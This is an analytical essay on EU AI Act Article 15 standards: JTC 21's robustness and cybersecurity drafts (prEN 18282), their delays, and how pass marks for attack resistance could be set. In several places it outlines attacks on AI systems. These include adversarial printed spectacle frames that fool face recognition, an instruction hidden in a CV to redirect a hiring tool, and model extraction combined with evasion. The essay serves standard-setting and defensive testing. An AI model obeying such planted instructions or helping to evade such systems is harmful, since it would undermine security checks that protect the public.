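Standards can fix much of this by defining their terms. Ilyes Azouani, who directs an AI testing laboratory, contributes to the robustness draft, which JTC 21 has since renumbered prEN 18229-5. He writes in his StandICT.eu profile that a clear split between robustness and cybersecurity avoids duplicate or contradictory evaluations. Nolte and colleagues also suggest a practical test for whether a weakness is specific to AI, which is whether it would disappear if rules written by people replaced the model. An instruction hidden in a CV would have no effect on a hiring tool that only counted years of experience, so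 that weakness is specific to AI. A stolen administrator password would still work, so that weakness is not.

Definitions do not settle how much resistance the Act requires. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as the specific meaning of an "appropriate" level of robustness, and conclude that the duty is slightly stricter for accidents than for attacks. They suggest that providers have more control over accidents than over attacks. That is not true in every case, since the camera's provider has no more control over the evening sun than over the banned visitor. Even the stricter duty is not absolute, because Article 9 allows an acceptable residual risk.

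Nolte and colleagues give two reasons why nobody can expect a complex model to resist attacks fully. Providers cannot foresee every attack, and they cannot guarantee a defence even against a known one, because attackers adapt. Nolte and colleagues still ask for standards that define the required level, but they leave specific metrics and thresholds to future work.

The choice of metric can mislead. Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on normal inputs and on disturbed ones, so the result depends on how they measure accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking". For example, if the stadium camera's provider lowers the alarm level from 0.70 to 0.60, the camera catches the visitor whose printed frames bring the score down to 0.65. It then looks more robust, although the model is just as easy to fool as before. More innocent visitors who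 resemble someone in the photographs will also set off the alarm. A sound test would therefore limit false alarms as well as misses.

Nolte and colleagues also disagree with the JRC about what an assessor should examine. They read Article 15 as requiring assessors to assess each component separately, including each model, and then combine the results for the system. On the JRC's reading, the identity check at the gate could make up for a weak face recognition model. Nolte and colleagues would want the model's own results too, and paragraph 5 gives them some support because it lists training data, pre-trained components and inputs as targets of attack. But they offer no rule for combining the results, and they acknowledge that defences can interact. It seems more workable to base the verdict on the whole system and use the component tests to explain it.

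### Leaving the pass mark to the provider

None of these authors offers a number that would suit every system. The alternative is to standardise the provider's procedure. The provider would work out who might attack the system, what they could gain and what access they would have. It would then choose tests to match, set and justify a pass mark, run the tests and document the results. Azouani similarly describes the robustness draft as having providers and laboratories set thresholds from "the risk acceptability criteria".

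Bisconti and Galisai also say that people independent of the development team should carry out the attacks and that the library of simulated threats should be updated regularly. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, they say the provider should release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to verification methods, such as checking whether the provider has exposed the system to extreme loads or has a way to detect changes in its data. These checks are usually easy to carry out and have a clear answer. But a system that does badly under extreme loads could still pass if the assessor checks only whether the provider ran the test.

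Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) object in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that seemingly technical choices involve value judgements. When a provider chooses which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the threshold, it also decides which errors other people will have to live with. The researchers expect the harmonised standard on accuracy to support procedural compliance and leave these judgements to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies.

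This argument is about accuracy, but it applies at least as well to attacks. Suppose the camera's provider decides that missing 30 per cent of visitors in printed frames is acceptable, because a stricter setting would create queues and annoy its customers. The people a violent visitor might hurt have no say in that decision. If a cited standard required only a reasoned choice, the presumption of conformity could protect the provider's figure, and an authority that thought 30 per cent was too high would have to show why. A purely procedural standard could thus leave the authority in a weaker position than no standard at all.

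Defenders of the procedure can answer that the choice is not entirely free. Article 9 still requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and a stadium that disliked the figures in the instructions for use could buy another camera. That option helps customers more than the people being filmed, who never see the instructions. The practical burden is still on providers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (November 2026) includes a compliance checklist with questions for providers about which numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness and which thresholds indicate an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

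### Attack testing without proof

Security certification has worked for decades without proof that products are secure. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products such as smart cards, evaluators try to break the product and rate the effort a successful attack would need, based on the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access involved. A product passes if attackers below a stated level cannot break it, though more capable attackers might.

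Practitioners who test AI systems by attacking them take a similar view. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, argues that a sufficiently well-resourced attacker can always succeed, and that the aim should be to increase the resources an attack requires. The paper predicts that defenders will largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers exploited widely in the early 2000s.

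The comparison with certification is sound within limits, but the prediction is less certain. A buffer overflow has an identifiable cause in the code, which programmers can remove or avoid by using languages that prevent it. The weakness exploited by the printed frames has no such cause to remove, and retraining the model may only move the weakness. Ratings of the effort an attack requires also go out of date quickly when someone publishes software that does the difficult part.

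Still, a requirement can be testable even if no defence is guaranteed to work. No fire door withstands every fire, but a laboratory can test whether a door withstands a standard furnace for 30 minutes, because the requirement specifies the furnace and the time. A standard for the stadium camera could likewise specify the attacker's equipment, access and preparation time.

Unlike a fire in the furnace test, an attacker can read the test and choose a different attack. Suppose a standard contained ten printed patterns and every laboratory in Europe found that the camera recognised all the volunteers who wore them. The result would be repeatable, but the provider might have trained the model on those ten patterns, and a visitor who computed an eleventh could get past the camera unrecognised.

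Letting testers design their own attacks makes the test more relevant but less repeatable, since a skilled team may find a pattern that another misses. Only passes are less repeatable, however, because any laboratory can confirm a failure. A standard that lets testers design their own attacks should therefore at least specify their time, their access to the model and their qualifications.

### Three rules for one camera

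The stadium camera can be used to compare three ways of writing the requirement. All the figures here are invented for illustration.

A fixed threshold might require every high-risk image recognition system to remain correct on at least 50 per cent of test images when a standard attack can change each brightness value by up to four levels. A fixed procedure would require the provider to analyse threats, document its tests, and choose and justify its own pass mark. A sector threshold for face recognition at public venues might apply to a test in which 20 volunteers wearing printed frames each walk past the camera ten times. The system could miss at most 20 of the 200 passes, with a separate limit on false alarms.

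| Rule | Repeatability | Relevance to the stadium | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold for all image systems | High if the standard fixes the attack, images and settings | Low: tiny changes across a picture are unlike printed frames | Fast: better attacks and better models both make the figure obsolete |
| Fixed procedure, provider's own pass mark | High for the paperwork, low for the verdict | Potentially high, if the threat analysis is honest and competent | Slow: the provider can add new attacks without a new standard |
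| Sector threshold | Fairly high, except near the pass mark | High for the attacks it includes | Medium to fast: the test method may last, but the patterns will not |

If the camera's true miss rate were exactly at the 10 per cent limit and the passes were independent, two laboratories running the sector test would reach opposite verdicts about half the time. The test would be much more consistent for rates further from the limit. A camera that missed 5 per cent would almost always pass, and one that missed 15 per cent would fail about 97 times in 100. In practice, repeated passes by the same volunteer resemble each other, so the results would vary more. Bisconti and Galisai allow for such variation by defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, and want laboratories to report the spread of their results.

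The fixed procedure has a more serious problem with repeatability. If one provider accepted a miss rate of 5 per cent and another accepted 30 per cent, two identical cameras with a miss rate of 10 per cent would get opposite verdicts, even if both laboratories measured them perfectly. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but letting providers choose the threshold leaves considerable room. According to the scope that the German standards body DIN publishes for the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal. Such criteria help an assessor only to the extent that something other than the provider's preference determines the goal.

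A universal threshold would be of little use for this camera, because it would set a precise limit for the wrong attack. It would be better for a general standard to fix the procedure and for sector standards to set pass marks where people broadly agree on the harm and the likely attackers. Such pass marks may be feasible sooner for face recognition than for hiring tools, where attackers can write any instruction in a CV.

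Tests written into a standard would still go out of date. Nannini and colleagues report that surveys of attacks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, appeared too late for the January 2026 working documents on cybersecurity. Even after the quality management standard was adopted, it took three months to gain legal effect. A standard could avoid this delay by requiring tests against a list of current attacks kept outside its text. But the Commission would then give a presumption of conformity to systems that had passed tests it had never assessed.

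## The missed deadline of 2025 and the measures to speed up drafting

CEN and CENELEC missed the 30 April 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards, and then the replacement deadline of 31 August. By December, neither draft for Article 15 had reached enquiry. WG 4 planned to open its draft on accuracy and robustness to comments in February 2026. WG 5 was rewriting its cybersecurity draft because the Commission had found that it did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

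### Planned and actual dates

JTC 21's leaders knew early on that they had little time. In *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), slides for a February 2024 conference, they wrote that harmonised standards usually take three to five years and asked how to write them in two. Their main answer was to borrow from ISO and IEC, ETSI and other organisations wherever possible. The slides also list the AI trustworthiness framework, from which the accuracy and robustness draft later came, for publication in 2026, at least eight months after the deadline.

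The delay became public in summer 2024. On 1 August, Brandstätter (2024) reported in *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* that JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben, expected the standards by the end of 2025.

When JTC 21 met in Turin in November 2024, it had less than six months left. WG 5 had only just agreed on the structure of the cybersecurity standard, according to ETUC, and WG 4 circulated a working draft of the trustworthiness framework just after the meeting. The Commission urged the experts to work faster. WG 5 met its next target in January 2025, when it opened a committee ballot, in which national standards bodies comment and vote before enquiry.

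In February JTC 21 sent the Commission provisional drafts of six standards, including the trustworthiness framework and the cybersecurity standard. About a dozen officials reviewed them against the checklist for the HAS assessment. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and how they fitted together. It did not say which drafts had which problems, or whether the requirements were too detailed or too vague. ETUC reported that by April the working groups had preliminary assessments of five of the six drafts, including both that matter for Article 15.

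Two weeks before the deadline then in force, 30 April 2025, CEN-CENELEC told a journalist that work on the standards would extend into 2026. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) gave the due date as August 2025, but the Commission had only proposed that date at the time.

In June ETUC expected the cybersecurity enquiry to open in July, but in September it still expected the enquiry to open "shortly". WG 4 meanwhile split the trustworthiness framework in two because its parts were progressing at different speeds. According to ETUC, transparency, logging and human oversight were further ahead than accuracy and robustness.

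The deadline in M/613 was 31 August 2025. On 23 September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat told a Council working party to expect the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Its slides, published by the Council of the EU, give the new deadline as August 2026.

| Draft | Plan made | Planned step | Position by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | February 2024 | Publish in 2026, as part of the trustworthiness framework | Still a draft |
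| Accuracy and robustness | May 2024 | Reach the next drafting stage on 17 July 2024 | Working draft of the framework circulated in November 2024 |
| Accuracy and robustness | April 2025 | Open enquiry in summer 2025, like other drafts | No enquiry; separate draft after the split |
| Accuracy and robustness | December 2025 | Open enquiry on 11 February 2026 | Committee ballot starting |
| Cybersecurity | December 2024 | Open committee ballot by January 2025 | Ballot opened in January 2025 |
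| Cybersecurity | June 2025 | Open enquiry in July 2025 | No enquiry |
| Cybersecurity | September 2025 | Open enquiry "shortly" | No enquiry; Commission reviewed the draft |
| Cybersecurity | December 2025 | Issue a new draft before Christmas and settle comments by the end of January 2026 | Rewrite under way |

The delay left providers less time to apply the standards. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI applications. They concluded in March 2025 that providers needed at least twelve months between the arrival of the standards and the start of the high-risk duties, then due in August 2026, but would have only about six. If the standards arrived in the last quarter of 2026, providers would have no time unless the EU postponed the duties, as the Commission proposed in November 2025.

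JTC 21 tried to soften the effect of the delay by starting a technical report on what companies should expect from the coming standards. The report can help them plan, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

### Causes of the delay

According to ETUC, the Commission's representatives said at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The committee's meetings had nevertheless been growing, from more than 120 attendees in Turin in November 2024 to more than 160 at the next meeting, in Stavanger in May 2025, and about 200 people registered for Copenhagen.

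These facts are compatible because many of the newcomers had never written a standard. A newcomer can send in comments straight away, but someone with experience has to turn them into requirements that an assessor can check. The secretariat listed this inexperience among its difficulties in its presentation to the Council working party. In their slides of February 2024, JTC 21's leaders had already appealed for "people who can write (!)" and for people who could build consensus. In December 2025 the group drafting the standard on datasets was still asking for more contributions.

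People involved in the work put more weight on its novelty and on the need for consensus. The secretariat described the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind. The Substack newsletter adamleonsmith similarly argues that the EU was asking for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. This fits Article 15 well, since ENISA's 2023 study found that defences against adversarial examples and data poisoning were still at the research stage. The committee therefore had to decide what good practice should be, which takes longer than writing down settled practice.

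The number of documents made drafting harder. In March 2025 Kilian and colleagues counted about 35 standardisation activities under the Commission's request, and many of them affected one another. Cybersecurity risks, for example, could belong in WG 5's standard, the general risk management standard, or both. WG 5 and the risk management group held a joint meeting about this in spring 2025 and were still discussing it in September. The experts writing the dataset standard were also considering contributions on data poisoning, one of the attacks that Article 15(5) names. If the groups had worked separately, a provider might have faced two sets of rules for the same poisoned dataset.

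National standards bodies sent in very large numbers of comments:

- more than 2,000 on the first draft of the trustworthiness framework
- more than 1,300 on risk management
- more than 1,100 on quality management

WG 4 met every week to work through the comments on its framework. At 50 comments a meeting, 2,000 would take 40 weeks, although ETUC says the group first shortened the list drastically. Some comments also remained unsettled after they were answered, and by December 2025 the risk management group was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points.

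The experts' time was also limited, since CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. In March 2025 JTC 21 issued a health and safety paper with advice on managing the stress of heavy workloads, and another paper on running meetings with many experts. The EUACT-AI project offered funding to experts who took part in meetings and helped write the drafts. Its call for applications closed on 27 March, about a month before the deadline.

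The deadline itself was probably the biggest problem, though all these explanations are plausible. Standards usually take three to five years, and the Commission adopted its request in May 2023, so they would have been ready between mid-2026 and mid-2028. Work on the cybersecurity standard began only in autumn 2024, which left WG 5 about half a year. More experts might have saved some months, but hardly enough to meet the deadline.

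Delays of this kind are also common in EU product law. According to adamleonsmith, the revision of a European cement standard had been under way for more than a decade. The newsletter's comparison with the Radio Equipment Directive, the EU law on wireless products, is more useful. Until harmonised standards for some of the directive's cybersecurity requirements arrived in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body. Without harmonised standards, providers of biometric systems such as the stadium camera would be in a similar position under the AI Act.

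### The technical boards' decision of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC first tried milder measures. They shortened administrative steps, allocated more resources and asked national bodies to send better comments that reflected a national consensus. The risk management group moved its catalogue of risks into a separate document so that the main text could go ahead.

On 30 September 2025 the two organisations' technical boards, which oversee all their standards work, stopped registering new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. According to ETUC, the pause was to last until the requested standards had been through enquiry and the responsible working group had dealt with the comments.

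At their joint meeting of 14 to 16 October, the boards changed the procedure itself. They made two exceptions for the AI standards, with the aim of having them available by the fourth quarter of 2026:

- A small drafting group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments".
- A draft that won a positive vote at enquiry could go straight to publication without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version and start preparing it immediately after publication.

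CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts in their public statement. The law firm CMS says in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that the drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The robustness draft was probably among them, because it is one half of the former trustworthiness framework. CMS does not mention cybersecurity.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the decision unprecedented and reported strong opposition from the specialists involved. A day later, on 23 October, the leaders of several standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. In their letter, summarised in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they argued that giving the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation.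 According to CMS, drafters also warned that the faster process was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the departure from consensus was "exceptional" and meant to ensure timely delivery, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). In their fuller statement, they called the measure temporary and said they had consulted their institutional partners and the organisations that EU law recognises as representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. They added that working groups would still see each draft and that enquiry would remain open to everyone. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair then drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account, but did not describe the plan.

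The reply is less convincing because the boards made both exceptions. An open enquiry can make up for a small drafting group if the comments can still change the text. Suppose a laboratory noticed at enquiry that a robustness test for cameras used only footage from clear days. The working group would normally have to consider that comment before the formal vote, but under the exception the test could be published unchanged and remain until the next version, for which the boards set no completion date. A national body that objected could vote against the whole draft, and the Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but neither could correct the test.

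There is still a reasonable case for the boards' actions. Reaching agreement was clearly taking much of the drafting time, with thousands of comments and hundreds of requests to reconsider. A first version with a known weakness may also be more useful to providers than no standard, especially for tests that will soon need updating anyway.

The robustness draft moved faster afterwards. In September it was the less advanced half of the framework, but by December WG 4 was starting a committee ballot and had a date for the enquiry. The split may have helped as much as the boards' decision did. The quality management standard took about nine months from the start of its enquiry to adoption. At that pace, an enquiry opening on 11 February 2026 would lead to adoption in November, leaving little time before the end of the fourth quarter.

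### The Commission's review of the cybersecurity draft

A shorter voting procedure could not help the cybersecurity draft, because the problem was its content. In December 2025 ETUC reported that the Commission had previewed the draft and identified "a series of improvements required" before it could qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, aiming to issue a new version before Christmas and finish dealing with comments on it by the end of January 2026.

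The faults are not public. ETUC does not name any, and the draft was confidential, so outside specialists who might have had a solution could not know what the problem was. Some of the problems from the February 2025 review may have persisted, but no public evidence confirms this.

The setback is surprising because the Commission had already assessed an earlier version in February, and its officials could attend WG 5's meetings throughout. The revisions may not have gone far enough, or the second review may have been stricter. The Commission had also changed its requirements in June, when it adopted M/613 while WG 5 was still working through comments on its draft. M/613 required the standard to cover all of Article 15(5).

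The review was at least well timed. If the draft had gone to enquiry in July 2025 as planned, national bodies would have spent months commenting on a text that the Commission was not prepared to cite.

At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission pressed JTC 21 to deliver the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. In April, a Commission spokesperson had mentioned possible "alternative solutions" if the standards were late, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. But by 20 November, a Commission official was saying there was "no plan B", according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *There's no plan B over AI Act’s standards, EU Commission official says*.

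The European Commission told the Ombudsman in its reply that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps caused by the delay. Guidance might explain how the Commission interprets Article 15, but following it would not give a provider a presumption of conformity. Following common specifications would, but the Commission was not planning any. It would reconsider only if CEN and CENELEC delivered a standard that failed its assessment, and the cybersecurity standard was still a draft.

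## The draft cybersecurity standard of May 2026

JTC 21's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, about five months after WG 5 began rewriting it to meet the Commission's objections. It covers data poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks specific to AI, and leaves the protection of servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. It has a clause on testing, with a subclause on acceptance criteria, but their wording appears only in the full draft, which standards bodies sell. As of December 2026, the result of the enquiry is not public.

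### The public text

The online catalogue iTeh Standards offers a free sample of the draft with the contents list, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. The sample stops before clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements and take up about 25 pages. The contents list shows the subjects and lengths of these clauses, but not what a provider has to do. The German standards body DIN sells the complete draft from €149.80.

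The sample also lacks Annex ZA, the table linking the draft's clauses to the law. According to the introduction, the draft is meant to support Article 15(5), but without the table readers cannot tell how much of that paragraph the presumption of conformity would cover. Commenters on the quality management standard could read the whole draft, because the Greek standards body posted CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) on its website.

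Public comments by people who have read the full cybersecurity draft are rare. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, who convenes WG 5 and works for the German company neurocat, makes some in a StandICT.eu profile. Seyerlein-Klug says the standard is designed to help companies, including small ones, certify their own systems. According to the profile, there is "unfortunately" no simplified version for small companies, but Seyerlein-Klug considers the text as straightforward as possible.

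The wording matters more where a provider may assess its own system. The provider's staff are then the first to decide whether a test result is good enough, and an authority may look at the file only after something has gone wrong. Vague criteria will therefore tend to favour the provider at first.

### Scope

The draft's scope closely follows Article 15(5). It covers organisational and technical solutions over the whole life of a high-risk AI system and repeats the paragraph's list of five AI-specific threats and weaknesses. According to the scope, the standard will also provide "objective criteria", which the Act does not mention, for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal.

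The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. A provider could meet every clause and still protect its server with an easily guessed password, so an assessor needs separate evidence about the server. According to the introduction, conventional requirements still apply and other standards typically cover them, but the introduction does not name those standards. Annex C lists related standards for information only.

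This exclusion may also limit the presumption of conformity. M/613 asked for a standard that covers the whole of Article 15(5), which is not limited to AI-specific attacks. Unless JTC 21 claims otherwise in Annex ZA, a provider that followed only prEN 18282 would have no presumption for conventional attacks.

The boundary is not always clear. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to raise the stadium camera's alarm level from 0.70 to 0.95. A banned visitor who normally scores 0.80 can then walk past without triggering the alarm. Stealing the password is a conventional attack, but the alarm level may be part of what the draft calls "configuration", the settings that influence a model's behaviour. The definitions also include an attack in which malicious code hidden in a model file runs when someone loads the file, which many security engineers would treat as an ordinary software problem.

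The draft has no normative references, so an assessor can judge compliance without checking any other standard. This also avoids a problem under M/613, where a mere reference to another standard cannot count as coverage. But it leaves the draft without any compulsory outside test methods, such as those in the ISO/IEC series on neural networks. Any binding detail about testing has to be in the draft itself, and its testing clause is less than four pages long.

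CEN-CENELEC's definition of cybersecurity for AI systems could cause trouble. It comes from Recital 76 of the Act and refers to "malicious third parties", whereas the introduction to prEN 18282 follows Article 15(5) in referring to "unauthorized" third parties. For example, a stadium visitor who wore printed spectacle frames as a protest against face recognition would be unauthorised but hardly malicious.

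### The four principles

The introduction sets out four principles for interpreting and applying the draft. The first is that the draft applies to high-risk AI systems, and providers of other systems can also use it. The second is that it complements conventional security and does not replace requirements on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights.

Principle 3 gives providers the most freedom. Because AI security techniques are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of system than others, it allows alternative measures where a specific technique is not "reasonably attainable". The provider must be able to justify these measures in the technical documentation.

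There are good reasons for this. Randomised smoothing, for example, might be too slow for a camera at a busy gate, so a provider could use a detector for printed patterns instead. But the principle does not specify whether cost alone can make a technique unattainable, or require the alternative to work as well as the technique it replaces. A provider might therefore write a good justification for a weak defence.

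The principle's legal status is uncertain too. It appears in the introduction, outside the numbered clauses, and uses the verb "can", which a note in the draft's definitions says "represents a possibility". Clauses 5 to 12 might repeat it as a permission. This uncertainty could affect who assesses a stadium camera. Under Article 43, the camera's provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. If an authority decided that using an alternative measure meant applying the standard only in part, the provider would need a notified body.

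Principle 4 is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft gives no guarantee against every attack. The draft aims for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art. As with Article 15(5), a successful attack after release would therefore not prove non-compliance. The principle does not help an assessor decide how much remaining weakness is too much.

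### Circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks

Clause 5 covers the overall cybersecurity framework, including required outcomes. Clauses 6 to 9 then deal with four subjects in turn:

- the circumstances in which the system operates, and its assets
- its AI-specific vulnerabilities
- the threats to it
- the resulting risks

Clause 6 takes its title from Article 15(5), which requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". CEN-CENELEC defines circumstances as short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk in a particular situation, and the environment as the sum of long-term factors. At the stadium, a crowd rushing the gates just before kick-off would be a circumstance, and the layout of the gates would be part of the environment. A provider has to consider both, and it is odd that the definition of "circumstances", the term used in the Act, covers only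 short-term conditions.

The draft standard covers vulnerabilities and threats in separate clauses because identifying them requires different knowledge. A model's excessive reliance on the area around a person's eyes is a vulnerability, which the provider's engineers can find by studying the model. They may have to ask the stadium's security staff about threats, such as a banned visitor who wants to attend the match and has a printer. Each clause has a subclause linking its results to those of the other clause and to the measures.

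Annex D, a list of AI-specific assets, is the draft's only normative annex. Annex A gives non-binding examples of circumstances, threats, vulnerabilities and measures. Annex B recommends organisational controls, such as adding AI to a company's information security system. Following Annex B would add nothing to the presumption of conformity, because only normative clauses count towards Annex ZA.

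### The measures in clause 10

Clause 10 works like a grid. It lists five attack types and, for each, has subclauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. That makes 25 subclauses of about half a page each. Clause 11 contains tests with similar names:

| Attack type in clause 10 | Meaning in the draft's definitions | Most similar heading in clause 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data that the system retrieves in use | Poisoning resistance testing |
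| Model poisoning | Manipulating a model's parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components | Poisoning resistance testing |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | Altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | Adversarial testing |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting or reconstructing training data, model parameters or hidden instructions | Confidentiality testing |
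| Model flaws | A weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation | Model or algorithm exploitation testing |

The Act lists the five kinds of measure but does not explain them. CEN-CENELEC defines detection as identifying an attack or an attempted attack during training, deployment or use. It defines control as limiting the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. The sample does not include the definitions of prevention, response and resolution. In the ordinary sense of the words, the provider of a stadium camera might prevent evasion by training the model on partly covered faces, respond to a suspected attack by alerting a steward, and resolve the problem by retraining the model.

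With the grid, a provider has to consider what happens after a defence fails, which a list of recommended defences would not require. It is unclear whether a provider needs a measure for all 25 combinations, because in both the scope and the Act the measures apply "where appropriate". A provider that trains its model only on photographs it took itself might argue that it needs fewer measures against data poisoning than one that collects photographs from the internet.

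The definitions also affect what falls under each heading. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It does not require the change to be deliberate, so low sun reflecting off a visitor's glasses could qualify, although the Act treats that as a robustness issue. Printed frames might not qualify, because they change part of the picture a lot. The separate definition of model evasion solves both problems, since it requires an attacker and sets no limit on the size of the change. WG 5 could make the two definitions consistent by adding intent to the first.

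The draft's definition of a model flaw supports reading the term as a weakness and not an attack. The definition is slightly contradictory, however, because its main text describes a weakness "that is exploited", while a note explains that flaws exist independently of external attacks. An engineer who discovers a flaw before anyone has exploited it would want to follow the note.

Generative AI has its own subclause, 10.6, which covers systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. The subclause is at most about a page long and has no subheadings for the five kinds of measure. The definitions distinguish two forms of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system instructions during an interaction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system processes later, such as a document or a web page. For example, a job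 applicant could hide an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's AI tool later reads.

Treating generative AI separately is reasonable, because tests that limit the size of a change do not suit attacks written in ordinary language. But a page is not much space for a subject on which attackers keep finding new methods. Generative AI does not appear in any of the headings in clause 11, though the tests for other attacks or the red-team tests may cover it. It would be important for a recruitment company to check this before relying on the standard.

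### Testing in clause 11

The testing clause begins with general requirements and "life cycle triggers", presumably the events after which a provider must test. Without a rule on triggers, a provider could test a camera once, then replace its lenses, retrain its model and add a thousand photographs without testing it again. An assessor would need to know which of these changes are big enough to require a new test.

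Adversarial testing is the only type of test with its own subclauses. They cover general requirements, the choice of attacks, the design and execution of the tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The result of a test depends heavily on these assumptions, but the sample does not show whether providers may make the test easier by assuming a badly informed attacker.

The clause also covers "composite and red-team testing". If "composite" refers to combinations of attacks, such tests would fill a gap left by testing each attack separately. For example, an attacker might query a face recognition service thousands of times to build a copy of its model, then use the copy to design spectacle frames that fool the service. A confidentiality test could show that the copy was too poor to harm the provider's business, and an adversarial test could show that outsiders without a copy rarely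 succeeded. The system would pass both tests and still be vulnerable to someone who combined the two attacks. Red teams are more likely to try such a combination because they choose their own methods.

Subclause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, shares a single page with the subclauses on exploitation testing and red-team testing and the start of clause 12, so it can contain no more than a few short paragraphs. That is too short to set pass marks for many kinds of AI system, but long enough for a single pass mark or a general rule on how providers should set their own. The sample does not show which it contains.

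### Objective criteria and the risk management draft

The scope's promise of objective criteria could mean that the draft tells an assessor how well a system has to resist attack, or only that it provides a way to check whether a solution reaches a goal someone else has set. The wording refers to a "given" goal, which fits the second reading better. A limit of ten missed visitors in 100, for example, is objective whoever sets it. DIN also publishes another version of the scope on a project page, which does not mention objective criteria and describes the document as "not specific to any particular sector". It would be difficult for one standard to set goals that suit every sector.

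The provider also has a lot of freedom in estimating risk. According to its introduction, prEN 18282 provides methods for finding circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, which a provider can then consider in its overall risk management process, but it does not set up a risk management system of its own. JTC 21 has a separate draft standard for the overall risk management process, prEN 18228, which was also at enquiry in May 2026.

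According to CEN-CENELEC's description of its scope, the risk management draft, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If a provider finds that printed frames defeat its camera in 9 cases out of 100, the draft gives it a process for deciding whether that rate is acceptable. Unless clause 9 or 11 of the cybersecurity draft sets a limit, the provider makes that decision, subject to the Act and to any authority that later disagrees.

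Deliberate attacks are hard to assess with this process. The risk management draft treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A test can measure how often an attack works, but not how often someone will try it, so the provider has to estimate that from the attacker's likely motives and resources. The cybersecurity draft takes its definition of likelihood from ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and a note allows people to determine it "objectively or subjectively". Allowing subjective estimates is realistic, since there are no reliable statistics on how often banned football fans would try using printed frames, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise of objective criteria.

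The two drafts also differ on who bears the risk. A note in prEN 18282 associates cybersecurity risk with harm to an organisation, whereas prEN 18228 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". A provider that recorded only its own possible losses would therefore have little to enter into the risk management process.

Neither draft makes the other compulsory. The only normative reference in prEN 18228 is to a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. According to StandICT.eu, Seyerlein-Klug also contributed to the drafts on risk management, accuracy and robustness because of the many dependencies between them. Such overlaps can keep the texts compatible while the experts are writing them, but a provider needs the connections to be written down.

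### Illustration: the clauses applied to a stadium camera

This example, including the provider's decisions and all the figures, is invented. It follows the order of the draft's clauses for the stadium system that checks camera images against a list of photographs to identify banned visitors. The full text of the draft may require something different.

For clause 6, the provider describes the gates, the lighting and the staff. It lists the important assets, including the model, the training pictures, the photographs of banned visitors and the alarm level of 0.70. It notes that a visitor turned away at one gate can try another.

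For clause 7, engineers cover different parts of volunteers' faces and find that the model depends too heavily on the area around the eyes. For clause 8, the stadium's security staff describe a likely attacker as a banned fan with two weeks to prepare, a colour printer and a free face recognition program. Under clause 9, the provider decides that such a person could injure others and sets a limit of 10 misses in 100 attempts. It also allows at most 20 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary visitors, so it cannot meet the first limit just by lowering the alarm level.

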